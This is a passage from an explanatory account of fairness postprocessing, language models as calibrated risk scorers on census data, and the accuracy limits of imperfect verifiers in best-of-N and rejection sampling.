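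Hardt had an interest in the result because he co-invented the winning method, though Cruz had an interest in the opposite result. They published their code and the results for every model, so others can check them. Cruz also released the postprocessing software, error-parity, in January 2024 under the MIT License, which allows commercial use, unlike FairGBM's licence (Cruz, 2024, *Error-Parity*). The software works with any model that produces scores, and users can choose to equalise only the FPR, only the TPR, or the share of people flagged (PyPI, *error-parity*).

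### Limits and objections

The experiments are narrower than the title suggests. Cruz and Hardt tested five of the hundreds of fairness methods, because few have usable public code. Ten of the 11 scenarios come from one survey, and some were too easy to reveal differences between the methods. With only two groups, the most accurate model had a gap between them of less than ten points on four of the five census tasks, and less than one point on two. Cruz and Hardt advise against using those two tasks as fairness benchmarks.

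All the data were tabular, arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. The theorem requires scores close to the ideal, and gradient boosting is especially good at producing such scores from tabular data. Cruz and Hardt think this is why they never encountered a case like Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples. They didn't test images or text, and they acknowledge that scores may be further from the ideal on small datasets.

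While at Feedzai, Cruz objected that postprocessing needs each person's group at the time of the decision, and this objection still stands. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) note in *ABCFair* that meeting this requirement is often infeasible. A bank knows its applicants' ages but may have no record of their race, in which case it could postprocess only for age. FairGBM needs the groups only for training.

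The law may also forbid different thresholds for different groups. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which is very close to what postprocessing does. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex and age, among other things. Cruz and Hardt compare methods by accuracy and error rates, so a company would have to settle the legal question separately. FairGBM doesn't explicitly apply a different threshold to each group, but that alone wouldn't make it lawful.

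Some researchers reject the goal of equal error rates. Others, including Hardt in a textbook he co-wrote, see unequal rates as a reason to investigate rather than the thing to fix. Hardt and colleagues had illustrated the need for caution in 2016 with two lending models, one that uses group membership to predict repayment and another that uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Many people would call only the first model discriminatory, but both can produce identical statistics for outcomes, groups and scores, so no test based on error rates can distinguish them. Cruz and Hardt leave this debate aside and explain only how to equalise error rates if that is the goal.

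Error rates are also only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. If police records miss most crimes by one group, a model's measured error rates can be equal across groups when its real ones are not. Defrance and colleagues studied this problem using data on 856 school students. They trained models on people's guesses about how the students would do, then tested them on the students' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate at predicting the guesses but more accurate at predicting the results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the results. The dataset is small, but if this holds more widely, the method that performs best on biased records may be the wrong one to use.

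### Later tests

Defrance and colleagues also compared error-parity with nine other methods, using neural networks on census data. It did very well on yes-or-no decisions. Only error-parity and exponentiated gradient produced models that met the strictest limit on differences in the share of people flagged across sex, age and race. Error-parity's models were 77.5% accurate and exponentiated gradient's were 49.6%, compared with 78.8% for models with no fairness method.

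When the researchers judged the methods on scores, error-parity reduced AUC from 81.2% to below 70%, while one inprocessing method did not reduce it at all. Using thresholds to turn scores into decisions discards most of the ranking, which matters if a person will review the cases in order of risk.

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) supports Cruz and Hardt's conclusion using a different method. It applies inprocessing techniques to the predictions of a finished model, with results that match ordinary inprocessing "almost exactly". This suggests that developers can often train for accuracy first and adjust for fairness afterwards, though the adjustment is more elaborate than setting thresholds.

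Other recent results are less encouraging. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to data from areas including lending, criminal justice, health and education. Narla measured the gap between groups in the share of people classed as positive. The tool reduced this gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but increased it in three of the four where it started below five. The five failures among the 14 went away when Narla either left out very small groups or set the thresholds on data not used to train the model. Cruz and Hardt had large groups and had set their thresholds on separate data.

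*Fairness Theatre* (2026) covers software that universities buy to identify struggling students and can't retrain. It reports tests of six after-the-fact remedies on 42,138 student records. None of the remedies brought consistent gains, and improvements for one group came with new gaps for another.

None of these studies repeats Cruz and Hardt's full comparison. The view Cruz and Hardt challenged still appears in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview of the field. It says inprocessing typically achieves the best trade-off between fairness and usefulness, and recommends postprocessing mainly for systems already in use.

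## Language models as predictors and as checkers of answers (2024–2026)

Postprocessing needs good risk scores, and in 2024 Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested whether the language models behind chatbots can supply them. They presented the results in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* at NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference. They thought people were increasingly tempted to use these models for consequential decisions, for example by giving one a job applicant's CV and asking how likely the person is to do well. Applicants with identical CVs can turn out differently, so a good answer has to be a probability.

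Most tests of language models can't show whether a model gives good probabilities, because each question has one right answer and a perfect model would be certain of it every time. Suppose a model is 98% confident in everything it answers. It looks perfectly calibrated on an exam where it gets 98% of the questions right. But if 60% of people with a certain age, job and education earn over $50,000, the right probability for each of them is 60%, and the model's 98% is far too high.

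Cruz and his co-authors therefore used questions whose answers the available facts don't settle. Their software, folktexts, turns records from the American Community Survey into text, using the same five prediction tasks as the comparison of fairness methods. For each person, it writes a prompt in three steps:

1. It tells the model that the data describe someone who took part in a survey of US residents in 2018. Without this, the model couldn't know which population its scores should match.
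2. It lists facts about the person in short sentences, such as their age and occupation. The income task uses ten facts.
3. It asks a question based on the census questionnaire, with two possible answers labelled A and B.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and folktexts reads off the probabilities of "A" and "B". If A stands for an income above $50,000, the risk score is

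score = P(A) ÷ (P(A) + P(B)).

A model that assigns 30% probability to A, 50% to B and 20% to other words gets a score of 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so folktexts repeats the question with the answers swapped and averages the two scores.

To measure calibration, the researchers used the **expected calibration error** (ECE). They sorted people into ten equal-width bins by score and calculated

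ECE = (1 ÷ number of people) × sum over bins of |number of positives − sum of scores|.

In group A of the invented bank from the first section, the scores in the two bins add up to 15 and 10, which equal the numbers of fraudsters in those bins, so the ECE is 0. If the bank halved every score, the sums would fall to 7.5 and 5 and the ECE would rise to (7.5 + 5) ÷ 125 = 0.10, but the AUC would not change. A model that gives everyone the average rate has an ECE of 0 but an AUC of only 0.5, so both measures are necessary.

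### The 2024 results

The study covered 17 models: GPT-4o mini and eight pairs from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Gemma families. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The income test used records of 160,000 people. For comparison, the researchers trained logistic regression and XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, on 1.5 million other records. The language models received no labelled examples.

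They also tried prompting the model to state the probability as a number. The table shows some of the income results ("tuned" means instruction-tuned).

| Model | ECE, multiple choice | AUC, multiple choice | ECE, number | AUC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (tuned) | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
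| Llama 3 70B (tuned) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

XGBoost had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUC of 0.90, and logistic regression had 0.03 and 0.79. With multiple-choice prompts, every language model with at least 8 billion parameters ranked people better than logistic regression did, even though they were given no labelled examples, but their calibration was far worse.

Poor calibration also reduced accuracy, because a threshold of 0.5 can misclassify people when the scores are too high or too low. About 37% of the people earned over $50,000, so guessing "below" every time would be right 63% of the time. The tuned Llama 3 8B was right only 62% of the time, despite an AUC of 0.85. The tuned Gemma 7B had an AUC of 0.84 but predicted a high income for everyone, so it was right 37% of the time. Developers with some labelled records could recover much of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold, but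 language models were attractive here mainly because they seemed not to need such records.

Base and tuned models made different errors on multiple-choice prompts. Base models mostly gave scores near 0.5, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The base Llama 3 70B was under-confident: its average confidence in the likelier answer was 0.07 below its accuracy. The tuned version was over-confident by 0.22 and ranked people no better than the base version. Cruz and colleagues then gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's race and place of birth, which are weak predictors of income, and added facts two at a time. Both versions were less confident with fewer facts, but the tuned version's scores were always much more spread out.

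Asking for a number made most tuned models better calibrated but slightly lowered their AUC, probably because models choose from only a few numbers, so many people get the same score. The improvement varied by task. GPT-4o mini's ECE was 0.05 on income but 0.23 on employment, while the tuned Llama 3 70B had 0.25 on income and 0.05 on employment. A developer would need labelled data to find out which model to trust for each task.

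The researchers also checked calibration by race. With the tuned Mixtral 8x22B, Black people scored on average 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. If an Asian person scored 0.60, a Black person with the same chance would typically score 0.43 and fall below a threshold of 0.5. The gap was 0.13 for the tuned Yi 34B. These were the two worst cases, and some base models gave Black people scores that were too high. Cruz and Hardt's proof that one threshold is best for every group assumes calibration within each group, so it wouldn't apply to these scores.

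Cruz and his co-authors warned against using such scores in consequential decisions without a comprehensive fairness audit. They didn't think good calibration was enough, because it "says little about the potential impact" of a risk score. They cited research on how risk scores can harm vulnerable people and on the limits of predicting people's futures.

### Evidence from newer models

Later studies suggest that newer models rank cases better but still aren't reliably calibrated. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) used folktexts with four models on 31 datasets from areas such as finance, medicine and transport. The median expected calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B.

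Ren and colleagues disagreed with Cruz and his co-authors about the type of error. They often found that a model's scores were too high for everyone or too low for everyone, rather than too extreme at both ends. Such a model can rank people by risk, but its scores overstate or understate how common the outcome is. That should be easier to fix, since a developer may know the overall rate without having labelled records. They also found that a model's success at predicting one column of a dataset was a poor guide to its success on another.

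The hospital results in *MedJev* (2026) fit this pattern. MedJev, a medical decision model, predicted an average risk of death of 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. The ECE was 0.286, which equals the difference between the two figures, so the scores can't have been noticeably too low in any bin. Recalibrating the model with local data reduced its errors to about XGBoost's level, but a correction fitted on one benchmark didn't reliably work on another. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports similar variation for Jev, a model designed to return probabilities instead of text, with an ECE that ranged from 0.034 on one dataset to 0.29 on another.

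Some newer results are much better. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models estimated how often AI agents would succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.016 and 0.041. This task was easier than scoring individuals because the models estimated overall success rates and could see how other agents had done. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) covers how well models explain risks in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 got a calibration score of 0.96 for likelihoods and the next best model got 0.78, but no model scored above 0.40 on tasks about uncertainty.

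Language models without special training still seem a poor choice for the kind of work Cruz did at Feedzai. *VRLLM* (2026) gave frontier models 10,000 transactions to classify. Each generation of models ranked the transactions better than the last, but no model detected any of the target cases at the required false positive rate.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee correct conclusions about groups, either. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on labels from a language model, that infers voters' race from their names. Its ECE in Florida was 0.03, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own probabilities. But when the author used it to estimate racial gaps in turnout and income, the uncertainty intervals contained the true gap in only five of 12 cases.

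Analysts can also ask a language model to write the code for a predictive model, which raises a different problem. A child welfare agency, for example, may want to know which children would be in danger if it did nothing. Some high-risk children in its records came to no harm because the agency helped them, so a model trained on all the records may rate similar children as safe. One remedy is to train only on cases where the agency didn't intervene.

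Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with this problem. Without a hint, the six older models never did in the child welfare and healthcare tasks, while the five newer ones did in 23% of their child welfare answers and 2% of their healthcare answers. Another 57% of the newer models' child welfare answers mentioned the problem but included code that didn't fix it. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, the models got it right at least 99% of the time.

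### Harvard and the survey researchers

Cruz's two hosts at Harvard in the first half of 2025 had worked on related questions. Rediet Abebe, with Hardt and others, had studied predictions about pupils in Wisconsin's public schools. Sham Kakade had co-written papers on the calibration of language models and on models that improve by checking their own answers. Cruz lists no paper with either of them among his selected publications.

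During the stay, he announced that he would speak in St. Louis at an American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) session on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The session took place on 13 May, the day before the association's annual conference, according to AAPOR (2025). Its organisers included Frauke Kreuter, then AAPOR's president, and the computer scientists Richard Zemel and Shafi Goldwasser.

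Survey researchers were interested because AI developers have plenty of tests for skills but few for attitudes, behaviour and living conditions, according to the abstract in AAPOR's *80th Annual Idea Groups*. The organisers named Folktables, the census dataset on which Cruz had built folktexts, as a notable exception. They wanted to discuss how much a model can learn from biased surveys, how much high-quality data it needs, and whether new surveys could test models on events that happened after their training.

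AAPOR's *2025 presidential address* described alignment in survey terms, as the question of how to make sure that AI-generated data "genuinely reflect the world we live in". Cruz and his co-authors had already called models with such poorly calibrated multiple-choice answers unsuitable for generating synthetic data. If 60% of a group would answer yes and a model puts 98% on yes, a simulated survey would leave out almost everyone who disagrees.

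### When the checker makes mistakes

The newest paper on Cruz's homepage, *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is about what happens when a language model answers a question many times and an imperfect checker, or **verifier**, chooses among the answers. Florian Dorner, another doctoral researcher in Tübingen, is the first author, and Cruz and Yatong Chen contributed equally. The preprint came out in July 2025, and ICLR accepted the paper for 2026.

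Programmers can often check code by running tests, but most subjects have no such reliable check. Developers may then use a second language model as the verifier, and it will sometimes approve wrong answers. The paper covers two ways of using its scores:

- **Best-of-N** draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score.
- **Rejection sampling** draws answers one at a time and returns the first that reaches a chosen threshold.

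For a verifier, the TPR is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the FPR is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the language model is right with probability *p*, a fraction p × TPR of all its answers are both correct and accepted, and (1 − p) × FPR are wrong and accepted. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore

accuracy = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

If a model is right half the time and a verifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 40 correct and 10 wrong. Rejection sampling is therefore right 80% of the time. It takes two draws on average, because the verifier accepts half of all answers.

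Best-of-two also takes two draws but is less accurate. Both answers are correct 25% of the time. Another 50% of the time, only one is correct, and the chance that the verifier picks it equals the verifier's AUC. If the verifier only gives yes-or-no answers, its AUC is 0.8 here, so the accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65%. Rejection sampling does better because it stops as soon as the verifier accepts an answer and uses extra draws only after a rejection. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for the same average number of draws, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the verifier's ROC curve never gets steeper from left to right. Best-of-N is still more convenient because the number of draws is fixed and it can generate all the answers at once.

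A stricter threshold can raise accuracy further, but only up to a limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the FPR gives

accuracy = p × (TPR ÷ FPR) ÷ (p × (TPR ÷ FPR) + 1 − p).

TPR ÷ FPR is the slope of the line from the origin to the verifier's position on its ROC curve. As the threshold rises, the verifier accepts fewer answers and its position moves towards the origin, so this ratio approaches the slope of the curve there. If that slope is 4 and the model is right half the time, accuracy approaches a limit of 80% as the threshold rises and the model generates more answers. With a slope of 19, the limit is 95% if the model is right half the time and 68% if it is right 10% of the time. Accuracy can reach 100% only if, at some threshold, the verifier still accepts correct answers but no wrong ones. Best-of-N approaches the same limit.

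Early results don't reveal this limit, because they depend on the other end of the ROC curve. Suppose two verifiers are identical at every threshold up to the one in the example. With either, accuracy rises from 50% to 80% as the average number of draws goes from one to two. At their strictest thresholds, one verifier accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so it needs eight draws on average and accuracy is still 80%. The other accepts 40% of correct answers and no wrong ones, so it needs five draws on average and accuracy is 100%.

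Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, unless developers know more about the ROC curve, almost any early results are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. Accuracy can fall to 0% only if the verifier gives its highest scores to wrong answers, so that drawing more answers lowers accuracy. Even if developers rule that out, they still can't tell whether accuracy will level off below 100% or reach it.

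The researchers tested the theory with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH500, a harder set. The verifiers reasoned about each answer and scored it from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They also generated 1,000 answers to each of a few questions, and the formulas' predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. This match mainly confirms the mathematics, since they used the same answers to estimate the ROC curve and to measure accuracy.

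The tests on the full datasets are more informative, because the proofs apply only to one question at a time. A small Qwen model produced the answers, and two larger ones checked them. Rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N when both used the same small number of draws, but the difference disappeared as the number grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers did equally well with few draws but not with more, so a developer who compared them using few draws would have missed the difference. These findings have yet to be tested with stronger models or outside mathematics.

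Dorner and colleagues suggest that a flawed verifier may impose the same limit on reinforcement learning, where developers train a model to produce answers that the verifier rewards. They base this on a proof that if the reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts an answer, the ideal result of training approaches that of rejection sampling as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero.

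In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) objected that always discarding the answers a verifier rejects can move the selected answers further from the model's normal output than a developer wants to allow. They renamed the method "accept-if-correct" and proposed alternatives that sometimes keep a rejected answer. Their objection matters only to developers who set such a limit, and they found best-of-N preferable when the limit is loose.

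*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) bounds the accuracy lost when a verifier accepts wrong answers. The bound applies to a variant of best-of-N that draws N answers and picks at random among those the verifier accepts. The loss, measured against a verifier that accepts just as many correct answers but no wrong ones, is at most N times the average false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, five draws lose at most five percentage points, but at 100 draws the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing.
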